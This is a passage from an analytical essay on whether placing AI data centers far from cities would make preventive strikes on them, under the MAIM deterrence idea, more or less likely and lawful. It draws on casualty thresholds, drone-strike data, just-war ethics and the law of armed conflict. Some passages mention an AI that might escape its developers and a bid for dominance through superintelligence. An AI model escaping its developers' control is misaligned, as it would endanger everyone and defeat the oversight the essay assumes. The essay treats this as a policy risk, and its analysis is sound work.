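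Two months later, American intelligence placed bin Laden near a hunting camp in the Afghan desert, where there were few civilians. Officials again decided against a strike, this time partly because it might have killed visiting officials from the United Arab Emirates, whose help the United States wanted. A remote data center could also have few civilians nearby but host visitors whose deaths an attacker would want to avoid, such as engineers from a country the attacker hoped to keep out of the conflict.

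### Casualty estimates and approval thresholds

Modern armed forces use set procedures to guide these judgments. Before a planned strike, American officers estimate the harm to civilians nearby. They begin with simple checks, such as whether anyone lives within range of the blast, and estimate the number of casualties if simpler precautions leave civilians at risk. That estimate accounts for how many people are usually in such a place by day and by night. Officers can lower it by choosing a smaller weapon or a different hour. If it remains above a set number, a more senior official has to approve the strike.

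Requiring senior approval for strikes expected to kill many civilians makes them slower and more awkward to order, but does not forbid them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any airstrike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. *The New York Times* reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved every one. Commanders may have dropped or redesigned other strikes to avoid asking for approval.

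Governments also raise the thresholds when they feel threatened. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that within hours of the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Israel's military had authorized mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in a single strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had usually been five or fewer. Senior commanders sometimes approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

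The thresholds would matter less for an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data center than in an ordinary air campaign, because the head of government would almost certainly make the decision whether the estimate was 10 deaths or 300. The location could still influence which options the military presented and how it described them. A president would find a strike easier to approve if told that it would probably kill ten technicians than if told that it might destroy a school.

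One practical reason for sparing civilians would also be weaker for a strike on a data center. *Inconstant Care*, an article on public attitudes to protecting troops and civilians, cites research showing that when foreign forces fighting an insurgency kill local civilians, the survivors often turn to the insurgents. This is a serious concern for an army that has to keep operating in the area, but a government that fires missiles at a data center on another continent does not need local people's cooperation afterwards.

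### States that kill civilians deliberately

The strongest evidence against the idea that expected civilian deaths stop governments from using force comes from wars in which governments set out to kill civilians. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), the political scientist Alexander Downes argues that states do this mainly when they are desperate to win a long and costly war or reduce their own losses in it, or when they want to annex land and drive out the people who live there. Democracies have done it too. In 1945, after months of more selective bombing had failed to bring Japan close to surrender, the United States firebombed Tokyo and killed tens of thousands of people in one night.

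Treaties seem to have done little to prevent such attacks. In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that governments that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than those that had not, even when both sides had signed. Whether a state was a democracy made no clear difference either. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition and campaigns against guerrillas, and when they had ambitious aims.

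In terror bombing campaigns like these, the attacker wants civilians to die because their deaths put pressure on the enemy. A state bombing a data center wants to destroy the chips and gains nothing from killing people nearby, so if it has a choice of methods, it can avoid civilian deaths without giving up much. But a government willing to kill thousands of civilians on purpose to win a war would probably accept 70 incidental deaths to prevent a defeat.

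This is a serious problem for the premise, because MAIM is meant for governments that fear for their survival. A government that believed a rival was weeks away from permanent dominance would be desperate in something like Downes's sense, even though it had not yet fought a war. If it was willing to risk a war at all, it would probably attack a data center in a suburb as readily as one in the desert.

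But the desperation in Downes's cases mostly grew over months or years of fighting, as losses mounted and gentler methods failed. A government considering a preventive attack would be acting on a forecast, perhaps a disputed one, while still at peace. Officials who doubted the forecast could cite the expected deaths as a reason to wait. The prospect of civilian deaths should restrain governments most in less extreme cases, such as a strike meant as a warning or to slow a project that worried the attacker but did not threaten its survival. In those cases, moving the data center could make a real difference to the decision.

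### Whether the restraint binds China and Russia

All the survey experiments above took place in democracies. Dill, Myers and Schubiger cite research showing that public opinion influences American decisions about military intervention, and a president who ignores it may lose the next election. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin do not face the same risk. They also control far more of what their citizens learn about an attack, including how many people it killed.

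Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives little reason to expect restraint. Its forces killed thousands of civilians during the siege of Mariupol in 2022, and since that autumn Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power grid, leaving millions of people without electricity or heat. But Russia might be far more careful about killing Americans, because the United States, unlike Ukraine, has nuclear weapons. There is less evidence about China, which has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

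The contrast between democracies and autocracies may also be smaller than it looks. Valentino, Huth and Croco found no clear difference between them in major wars, which could mean that voters do very little to restrain democracies when the stakes are high. Autocrats can have selfish reasons to avoid killing foreign civilians. An American president would be under much greater pressure to retaliate if a Chinese missile killed 300 people in Memphis than if it killed ten technicians in West Texas. Chinese leaders could take that into account without caring about the victims or Chinese public opinion.

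The survey experiments mainly measure how Americans and their allies would feel about attacking another country, so they are most informative about American threats against Chinese data centers. Whether the Chinese or Russian government would hold back from attacking Colossus 2 probably depends more on fear of the American response than on sympathy for the people living beside it who would be killed.

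## Does making force less deadly lead to more of it, and is that a reason to leave civilians at risk?

Surveys can show that people dislike civilian deaths, but not whether governments attack more often once attacks kill fewer people. The closest historical test is the armed drone, which an operator flies from a safe distance, sometimes from another continent. The United States began killing suspected terrorists with drones after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and officials defended the practice partly by saying it spared bystanders.

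*A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum* (Anderson 2011) describes a reply to this defense that closely resembles the objection to remote siting. (Jus in bello is the law on how to fight, and jus ad bellum is the law on when a state may resort to force.) If drones do lower civilian casualties, that improves how the United States fights, but some critics claim that it also weakens a technologically advanced country's reasons not to use force at all.

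### Drones and the threshold for force

In *Drone Warfare* (2014), Sarah Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag argue that drones make war politically attractive because the country using them spends less money and loses fewer soldiers. They also think that Americans confuse precise weapons with humane ones. According to Mena's (2014) review of the book, this confusion worries them because it distances citizens from responsibility for what their government does. In an earlier article, *The Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contemporary Conflict* (2012), Kreps and Kaag argue that precision cannot settle the legal and political questions a strike raises, since a missile can hit its intended target even when killing that person is wrong.

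In *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation*, Zenko and Kreps (2014) call the problem moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they expect to bear fewer of the consequences. They report that senior American officials overwhelmingly agreed that drones had made it easier for civilian leaders to authorize force. Former Defense Secretary Robert Gates said in 2013 that drones let decision-makers see war as "bloodless, painless, and odorless". President Barack Obama admitted the same year that the government had come to see them as "a cure-all for terrorism".

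The government's behavior fits these admissions. Zenko and Kreps estimate that the United States had carried out 473 targeted killings outside battlefields since November 2002, about 98% of them with drones. From September 2011, its stated policy was a "strong preference" for capturing suspects over killing them. Zenko and Kreps count three known capture attempts and 194 drone strikes after that date. The strikes killed an estimated 1,014 people, 86 of them civilians.

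### Strikes and civilian deaths by year

If lower civilian casualties made force easier to use, strikes should have become more common as each one killed fewer bystanders. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) gives combined counts for strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, about 95% of which were by drone. The death figures below are midpoints between low and high estimates.

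| Year | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 57 | 103 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 101 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| 2011 | 88 | 60 | 0.7 |
| 2012 | 106 | 20.5 | 0.2 |
| 2013 | 53 | 23 | 0.4 |
| 2014 | 42 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 39 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2016 (to June 9) | 28 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

The change between 2009 and 2010 is what the critics would predict, with deaths per strike falling by almost 90% and strikes rising by 77%. But from 2012 to 2015 deaths per strike fell again, by about three-quarters, and strikes fell by 63%. The counts are also uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CIA drone strikes in Pakistan fall to lowest level in 8 years* (2016) recorded 128 strikes in Pakistan alone in 2010, more than the table gives for all three countries combined. The Bureau's figures show the same later decline, to 13 strikes in Pakistan in 2015.

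Even a perfect correlation between fewer deaths and more strikes would not show that one caused the other. Drones removed the risk to pilots at the same time as they reduced the risk to bystanders, so either change could have made presidents more willing to attack. Drones also made it easier to find targets. According to Zenko and Kreps, a typical armed drone can watch a place for up to 14 hours without refueling, while a piloted aircraft can stay for four to six at most. A government that finds more targets will probably attack more of them, whatever it thinks about casualties. The enemies changed too, as armed groups grew in some countries and weakened in others. Policy can also affect both numbers. Obama's 2013 guidance required near-certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, which would make strikes both rarer and less deadly.

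The number of American strikes in Somalia has depended heavily on who was president. New America's *So This Is What 'America First' Looks Like* gives 48 during Obama's two terms, 219 during Donald Trump's first term and 51 under Joe Biden, although all three had drones. Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* reports that in 2017 the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and required less certainty that civilians would not be harmed. The strikes therefore multiplied after the government accepted more risk to civilians, the reverse of the mechanism critics describe, in which making force less deadly leads to more of it.

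The number of strikes has since risen much further. The highest annual total in Trump's first term was 63, in 2019, according to Forever Wars' *The Largest and Bloodiest U.S. Battlefield in 2025* (2025). New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) counts 126 operations in 2025, and DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing* that the military had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in 2026 by December 3. US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates in 2025, so nobody can calculate deaths per strike from its figures for these years. A government can make strikes less politically damaging by withholding the death toll, even if the strikes kill just as many people.

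### What would have happened without drones

Some of these strikes may have replaced something worse. Kreps (2018), in the lecture slides *The Perils and Prospects of Drone Proliferation*, notes that the United States had carried out more than 500 strikes outside battlefields and asks whether it would otherwise have sent special forces or piloted F-16s 500 times. If so, drones spared lives without adding attacks, but if not, many of the attacks happened only because drones existed.

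The answer probably differs between war zones and other places. Kreps's slides show that drones carried out about 39% of British strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2015. Britain was already bombing Iraq with piloted jets, so many of the drone strikes there probably replaced jet strikes. For strikes outside war zones, Andresen argues in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* that comparing drones with jets and cruise missiles is a false comparison, because the United States uses drones in populated areas where it could not have used any other weapon. On this view, drones put more civilians at risk overall, even if each strike is more precise. But these extra strikes are a small share of all American air strikes. Airwars notes that attacks in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia were always far fewer than those on battlefields such as Afghanistan.

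A strike on a remote data center could likewise replace either a worse action or a milder one. A government might bomb the chips instead of starting a larger war to stop the project, or instead of trying another cyberattack if bombing no longer seemed much harder to justify. Replacing cyberattacks with bombing would move governments up MAIM's escalation ladder, which was meant to keep them on the lower rungs.

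Even where drones did lower the threshold for using force, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci doubts that casualties explain it. His *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* cites a 2013 speech in which Obama warned that sending troops instead of drones could make the United States look like an occupying army and set off an international crisis. Foreign governments may also tolerate drones more easily, and drone operations are harder to report on. None of these advantages depends on how many people a strike kills, and a missile attack on a Texas data center would have none of them.

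Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, whose argument Di Nucci discusses, also accept that drones make force easier to use, but they don't regret it, since drones make just wars easier along with unjust ones. They think fear of losing American soldiers helped keep the United States out of Rwanda, where a quicker intervention might have saved many lives. A supporter of MAIM could similarly argue that easier strikes would help stop a project that was about to lose control of a superintelligent AI. More frequent strikes would then be bad only if many of them were mistaken or started something worse.

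The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends drones by appealing to what an attacker owes to the people in danger. First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral* quotes him as calling drones "a morally preferable weapon" if they discriminate better than weapons that are less precise and riskier for their operators. His argument applies only when an attack is already justified, in which case choosing the bloodier method would harm people for no reason. *The Morality of Killing* (2012), a critic's blog post, quotes Strawser granting that drones could make it easier to go to war, but he does not think this possibility cancels the duty to use the safer weapon. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) explains that Strawser sees drones as one more step in a long history of moving soldiers farther from their enemies, so an objection to that distance would also apply to many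 weapons that people already accept.

Strawser's argument applies only partly to data centers. It implies that a government with good reason to strike should prefer the remote target, but it doesn't establish whether the government that owns the data center should provide a target that will tempt an attacker who has no good reason.

### Moyn's argument about humane war

In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn extends the worry from drones to the whole effort to make war less cruel. He starts from the claim, according to Just Security's *Oh, the Humanity*, that no earlier age tried so hard to limit the human toll of fighting. He then asks, according to the Quincy Institute's summary of the book, whether banning torture and limiting civilian casualties has only made the military enterprise sturdier. Moyn takes the idea partly from the novelist Leo Tolstoy, who believed, according to Publishers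 Weekly's review, that humane war would break out more often or drag on endlessly. In Moyn's account, more humane fighting weakened the American peace movement, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went on for years.

As evidence, these wars have the same problem as drones. They killed far fewer Americans than Vietnam had, and there was no draft, so the public had reasons to tolerate them that had nothing to do with Iraqi or Afghan civilians. The mechanism Moyn describes is also slow, working through years of public indifference, while a strike on a data center might be over in a night. It therefore bears more on whether the public would tolerate a long series of such strikes than on whether a president would order the first.

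Critics have also attacked the moral conclusion. Rice (2021), in a review of *Humane*, accuses Moyn of putting principle ahead of practical goals like reducing death and suffering. Dworkin (2021), in *Slouching Toward Humanity*, argues that the remedy for endless war must come from politics, not from sacrificing human rights. Someone who accepts the objection to remote siting could likewise support moving data centers away from cities and look for another way to discourage attacks on them.

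### How data centers differ from drones

Drones mainly benefit the attacker that chooses them, by keeping its own forces safe, whereas remote siting is chosen by the potential victim and spares the victim's civilians. A Chinese pilot or submarine crew would be in no less danger attacking West Texas than attacking Memphis. The officials whom Zenko and Kreps quote were mostly describing relief from the risk of American deaths and from the criticism that a troop deployment invites, and remote siting offers an attacker little of that relief.

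The targets also differ. American drones mostly hit armed groups that could not shoot them down or strike back at American cities. Kreps's slides quote an American general who called drones "useless in a contested environment" and rate their likely effect on wars between states as low. Zenko and Kreps agree that the advantages of drones won't by themselves make traditional wars between states more likely, though they expect more border incidents and miscalculations. Attacking a nuclear power's data center is much more dangerous than attacking a camp in Somalia, and putting the data center in a desert doesn't reduce that danger.

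Attacks *on* drones may be a better comparison, since drones are military targets with nobody inside. Zenko and Kreps report that Japanese defense officials said they were more likely to shoot down a Chinese drone over territory Japan claimed than a piloted Chinese aircraft. The officials' reason was that drones respond less well to warnings, so the lack of a pilot mattered, but not only because nobody would die. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, an Iranian commander said that his forces had spared a nearby American plane with 35 people aboard. The commander had an interest in sounding merciful, but Iran's choice to attack the uncrewed aircraft of a far stronger, nuclear-armed opponent fits the objection well.

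### Ramsey's babies on bumpers

If the people living beside a data center do make an attack less likely, as the objection claims, a government could protect its chips by leaving those people where they are. During the Cold War, the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey invented an analogy for threats of this kind, which Walzer (1977) quotes and criticizes in *Just and Unjust Wars*. In the analogy, nobody dies on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver has discovered a baby tied to the front bumper. Ramsey said that this would be "no way to regulate traffic" even if it worked perfectly, because it uses innocent lives as a mere means of restraining drivers.

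Ramsey criticized the threat to destroy enemy cities in a nuclear war by comparing it to tying babies to car bumpers to prevent reckless driving. Walzer, a political philosopher, thinks the comparison misdescribes that threat in two ways. The babies would be traumatized, while people living under nuclear deterrence are hostages "who lead normal lives" and hardly notice. The drivers also don't mean to kill the babies, while a government that threatens a city is ready to kill its people on purpose.

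Like Walzer's hostages, people who live near a data center in a city go to work and school as usual. But an attacker who wants to destroy the chips has no wish to kill them, so their deaths would be a side effect, like the deaths of Ramsey's babies in a crash. Walzer gives a closer example from the Franco-Prussian War, when German officers made civilians ride on military trains so that saboteurs would leave the trains alone. There, as with a data center, the side that wanted to protect an object kept civilians beside it.

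The owner's reasons make a moral difference. A company that builds in Memphis because it can get power there exposes its neighbors to danger, but it doesn't use them as protection. A government that considered moving the site and refused because the neighbors discouraged attack would be much closer to the German officers, even though it hadn't forced anyone to live there. The law of war also prohibits using civilians as shields, and that rule depends on similar questions about purpose.

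Ramsey's own solution ran into this difficulty. He wanted the United States to aim its nuclear weapons only at military targets, but he also counted on the prospect of civilian deaths near those targets to deter the Soviet Union from attacking. Walzer objects that anyone who designs a strategy around such deaths must accept responsibility for them, whether or not they are the aim. Someone who keeps data centers in cities to restrain the use of force must accept the same responsibility.

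Walzer calls nuclear deterrence immoral but thinks necessity may excuse it for now, because a country facing a nuclear enemy may have no other defense. Governments must meanwhile look for alternatives and even take risks to find them. By that standard, leaving people beside a data center to discourage an attack would be excusable only if nothing else could prevent a comparable disaster. A government that has not yet tried air defenses, a threat of retaliation or an agreement with its rival could not claim that.

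### How many lives remote siting saves or costs

A consequentialist, who judges a policy only by its results, could accept everything Ramsey says about the babies and still ask how many people would die if the data centers were moved and how many if they stayed. If moving them made war slightly more likely, the extra deaths might outnumber the lives saved among people who live near them now.

The expected deaths from a choice of site are *p* × (*d* + *q* × *W*), where *p* is the chance of a strike, *d* is the number of people the strike itself would kill, *q* is the chance that it leads to a wider war, and *W* is the number who would die in that war. The earlier illustration put *d* at 70 for a night strike on a finished city campus and 10 for a remote one. A toll of 70 is realistic for an attack on infrastructure, since American airstrikes on a Yemeni fuel port in April 2025 killed at least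 84 civilians, according to *Trump Launched Nearly as Many Airstrikes in Five Months as Biden Did* (2025). For *W*, the Korean War is a useful comparison because American and Chinese troops fought each other in it. About two million civilians died in that war, according to the New Statesman (2019).

If a strike could never lead to a wider war, it would have to become seven times as likely before remote siting caused more deaths than it prevented, because 70 deaths is seven times 10. For a daytime strike on a campus under construction, where the tolls were 540 and 501, an increase of only 8% would be enough. The next table returns to the finished campus at night and adds the risk of a war that kills two million people, assuming this risk is the same for both sites once a strike has happened.

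| Chance that a strike leads to the wider war | Expected deaths per strike, city | Expected deaths per strike, remote | Rise in the chance of a strike that cancels the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | 10 | 600% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 30 | 200% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 270 | 210 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,070 | 2,010 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 20,070 | 20,010 | 0.3% |

In the last row, if a campus in the city had a 1% chance of being struck, remote siting would cause more deaths than it prevented once it raised the chance of a strike above about 1.003%. No survey or historical record could detect so small a change. Evidence that voters hardly notice differences of tens of deaths therefore doesn't refute the consequentialist argument, which requires only that the risk to civilians restrain attacks very slightly. A nuclear war could kill far more than two million people, which would lower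 the break-even point further.

The sum is just as sensitive to the chance that a strike leads to war. Suppose that chance starts at 1 in 100, and remoteness changes it without changing the chance of a strike. An increase to 1.003 in 100 would cancel the 60 lives saved. A decrease to 0.9 in 100 would save 2,000 more lives per strike, and attacks would then have to become 11% more likely to cancel the benefit. Delaney expects remoteness to lower the risk of escalation, perhaps because a government that has lost ten technicians is under less pressure to retaliate than one that has lost a neighborhood. Even a slight reduction in that risk could save more lives than sparing the neighbors does, and could offset a modest rise in the number of attacks.

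If the calculation guided policy, it would also justify measures that almost nobody would accept. If 70 expected deaths discourage an attack, 700 should discourage it more, so a government could save lives on average by building apartments around the data center. It would also have a reason not to evacuate the area in a crisis, because evacuation would make an attack more likely.

People living beside the city campus would have a particular reason to object to keeping it there. In the illustration, a strike kills 1% of those within a mile of the site. If a strike also had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed two million of the roughly 1.75 billion people in the United States and China, an average person's risk of dying in that war would be about 1 in 90,000. Moving the campus away would therefore make its neighbors safer unless the move made a strike nearly 900 times as likely. Keeping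 it in the city could still save lives in total, but only by exposing a few thousand people to a risk hundreds of times greater than the one it reduces for everyone else.

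## When does the law of war allow a strike on an isolated AI data center?

A government that wants to bomb a rival's data center must satisfy two separate bodies of law. The United Nations Charter governs whether it may use force against another country at all. The law of armed conflict governs what its forces may hit, and with how much care, once fighting has begun. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security that the rules on targets bind the aggressor and the victim equally. A tank factory is a lawful target even for a country that started the war illegally, and a country defending itself still breaks the law if it bombs a school on purpose.

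Both bodies of law apply from the first missile, because an armed conflict between states begins when one attacks the other. A surprise strike in peacetime must therefore satisfy both, and the data center's location matters mainly to the second.

### The Charter and preventive strikes

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, list three exceptions: the other state consents, the Security Council authorizes force, or the attacker is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. A rival is very unlikely to consent to a strike on its data center, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so self-defense is the only exception left.

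Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how long a state must wait before using force. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, cited by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions. On the strictest reading, a state may use force only after an attack. Many lawyers think it may also act first against an imminent attack. A few think it may use force to prevent a threat that might arise later, especially one to its survival, but Milanovic says most international lawyers find this position "legally untenable".

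"Imminent" can mean that an attack is about to happen, or that an enemy has the intent and capability to attack and this is the last chance to stop it. A supporter of MAIM could invoke the second meaning by arguing that no defense will work once a rival has superintelligence. But that meaning also requires evidence that the rival intends to attack, and building a powerful AI is not evidence of that. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering ordinary research, not a project weeks away from superintelligence, but a state striking such a project would also have to show that its rival intended to attack.

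The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs. The Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. After bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Israel and the United States told the UN that they had acted in self-defense. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls the attacks legally unjustified, as does the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues instead that Israel was lawfully responding to an imminent attack. Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other in 2024, so Israel had a stronger claim of self-defense than a state would have against a country that had only built a data center.

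When the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, it said it was defending Israel and itself in a conflict that had begun earlier. Its legal statement, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, did not rely on a right to prevent future threats. An argument based on an earlier conflict would not help a government that wanted to bomb a country with which it was at peace.

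Hendrycks and Khoja offer a different justification, that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that those rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully. On this view, the bid for dominance would be the aggressive act and sabotage would be self-defense. The Charter, however, permits self-defense against armed attacks, not bids for power, although the argument may describe how a frightened government would think. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted a limit.

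The argument would also apply to the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier AI companies plan to hand AI research over to AI, the step they consider the most likely route to dominance. If that were an act of war, China could claim a right to bomb American data centers.

States could try to change the law by treaty. The draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence projects, including the destruction of AI hardware. By joining such a treaty, states might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but they could not consent for a country that stayed out. The Charter also takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it.

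The other fear behind MAIM, that a rival will lose control of its AI, is an even weaker ground for using force under the Charter, because an accident is not an armed attack. A government might plead necessity, arguing that it broke a rule to avert a grave danger. However, the UN's International Law Commission does not accept necessity as an excuse for breaching the most basic norms, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

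Article 2(4) prohibits threats as well as attacks, which also creates a problem for deterrence. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data center in peacetime would therefore probably break the law even if it never carried out the threat.

None of this depends on whether the data center is in a city. Location could matter slightly once a state had a right to defend itself, because self-defense must be proportionate to the danger, and an attack that killed fewer people would be easier to justify as proportionate.

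The milder forms of sabotage are easier to justify. Corn and Jensen think secretly corrupting a rival's training data would usually fall short of a use of force. It might still break the rule against coercive interference in another state's internal affairs, depending on what the saboteur wanted to achieve. This could be a legal problem for MAIM, because its purpose in sabotaging a project is to pressure a rival into giving it up.

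### Military objectives

The main treaty on targets is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia and most European countries have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. In a war between the United States and China, both sides would have to follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they regard them as binding. Those rules are much the same on the basic points. The Pentagon accepts the Protocol's definition of a military objective in its law of war manual, and lawyers generally regard the basic rules on proportionality and precautions as custom.

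Article 52 divides all objects into military objectives, which an enemy may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. An object is a military objective only if it passes both parts of a test.

1. It contributes effectively to military action because of what it is, where it stands, how the enemy uses it or how the enemy intends to use it.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

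Neither part depends on how many people are nearby, so a missile factory in a suburb is still a target, and a data center full of hospital records does not become one by being in a desert.

An attacker has to apply the test to each target separately. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer from Just Security, explains that a state cannot declare an enemy's whole energy sector a military objective. By the same reasoning, it could not declare all of a rival's AI compute a military objective. If a campus has eight buildings and the army uses two, only those two can qualify.

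The advantage must also be military. According to the primer, a political, economic or psychological benefit is not enough, and neither is the general aim of pressing an enemy to give up. A limited strike meant only as a warning, to show a rival that the attacker was serious, would therefore fail the second part of the test.

### A remote campus training a military model

The United States could most easily justify a strike if it were already at war with China, and China were using a campus in the desert to train a model that selects targets for its missiles. Klonowska and Schmitt think that a data center used to train, update or run military AI clearly qualifies as a military objective. But if China had finished the model and copied it to army computers elsewhere, the campus would no longer qualify on that ground, because past training is not enough.

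Lawyers disagree about whether a data center is still a lawful target if others could take over its work. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several sites still offers a definite, though smaller, advantage. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, similarly holds that backups should not affect whether the advantage is definite. But Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that even a very valuable computer may not qualify as a military objective if the enemy has several alternatives. On their view, a country could make a campus harder to attack lawfully by building spare capacity elsewhere.

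Isolation helps the attacker at the next step, proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It sets no numerical limit. In the earlier illustration, a night strike on a finished campus killed 70 people in the city and 10 in the country. A military lawyer might approve both strikes if the model was about to decide the war, or reject both if destroying it would bring only a trivial advantage. Remote siting changes the legal answer only when the expected advantage is large enough to justify 10 deaths but not 70.

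Almost all the people killed at a remote campus would be workers, so the civilian toll counted against a strike depends heavily on their legal status. Civilian employees are protected from direct attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes the Red Cross's test for this. A person's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military or protected people, must directly cause that harm, and must be designed to help one side against the other. The paper warns that an aggressive enemy might argue that an engineer who refines a model for identifying targets meets this test. If lawyers accepted that argument, the civilian toll counted for a strike on a finished military campus could fall close to zero. It would be much harder to argue that an electrician wiring the next building meets the test, so the hundreds of builders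 at an unfinished campus would still count.

Article 57 then requires precautions. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and give an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit one. These duties are easier to meet at an isolated site. The attacker can strike at night, when fewer people are working, and a warning would give staff time to leave, while the owner could not move the building. But a warning might also give the owner time to copy the model, which an attacker could cite as a reason not to give one.

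Another part of Article 57 could make a remote site more likely to be hit. If an attacker can choose among several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers this rule customary international law. An attacker that obeyed it would bomb a military data center in a desert rather than an equally useful one in a suburb. The Intercept (2026) compares data centers to American nuclear missile silos. The United States put those silos in thinly populated states, by one account partly as a "nuclear sponge" to draw Soviet warheads away from cities. The rule would shift an attack toward the remote data center, but it would not give anyone a new reason to attack.

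### A remote campus training a commercial model

The projects that MAIM concerns will more often look like ordinary businesses. A company trains a general model for paying customers, and the armed forces may later find it useful. In one case described by *The Intercept*, the American military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. Anthropic had built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at an Amazon data center in Indiana. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told *The Intercept* that this past work does not make the Indiana site a target. It could become one if Anthropic were now using the site to improve the model for military operations, for example by fine-tuning how the model classifies objects.

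The Protocol allows an attacker to strike an object before any military use begins if the object's "purpose", meaning its intended future use, is military. Just Security's primer says the attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object this way, and that the mere possibility of converting it is not enough. By that standard, a data center running a powerful commercial model with no planned military use remains a civilian object, however much a rival fears the model.

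Alcala and Nasu would allow attacks on more data centers. They think data centers may qualify as military objectives even when armed forces are not using them, and that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show the enemy's intent. Servers might also qualify because of their exceptional computing power. Every frontier AI campus has such power, so an attacker could stretch this view to cover almost all of them. But Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that any data center is a target, and they still require a definite military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt add that a company's general relationship with the military is irrelevant unless the particular data center serves the armed forces or certainly will.

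If the attacker remains unsure whether a site is a military target, the prevailing view is that it must treat the site as civilian. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) emphasizes that the attacker must verify a target before striking it. Iranian state television described the strikes on Amazon's data centers as a way to identify the centers' military role, which reverses that order.

An attacker might instead try to justify a strike by the money a commercial campus earns. The United States claims a right to attack objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exported to pay for the war. The primer rejects this view, as do most states and commentators, because the link between revenue and fighting is too weak and nearly every productive business could become a target. An AI campus that earned billions of dollars might qualify under the American view even if the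 military never used its models. The United States has an interest in abandoning this view, since an enemy could cite it to justify bombing the world's largest AI data centers, most of which are American.

Fear of losing control of an AI is as hard to fit into this test as into the Charter. A commercial AI that might escape its developers could endanger everyone, but that danger does not contribute to the AI owner's military action. A state that bombed the campus for that reason alone would be attacking a civilian object, even if the strike killed nobody.

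### A shared cloud site in a city

Suppose a city data center runs intelligence software for an army along with hospital records and payment systems. Most lawyers think that once the army uses part of a building, the whole building becomes a military objective, even if most of the computing in it is civilian. The primer takes the minority position that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and precisely hit the part in military use. This would rarely protect a cloud data center because, as Hickey and colleagues point out, providers often separate military from civilian data only with software, on the same machines.

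A more practical disagreement is whether damage to the civilian servers counts in the proportionality calculation. Klonowska and Schmitt report that the United States and Israel would not count damage to civilian parts of the building if the attacker could not avoid hitting them. The ICRC would count that damage. Both approaches count deaths and injuries among civilians inside, and harm to neighbors.

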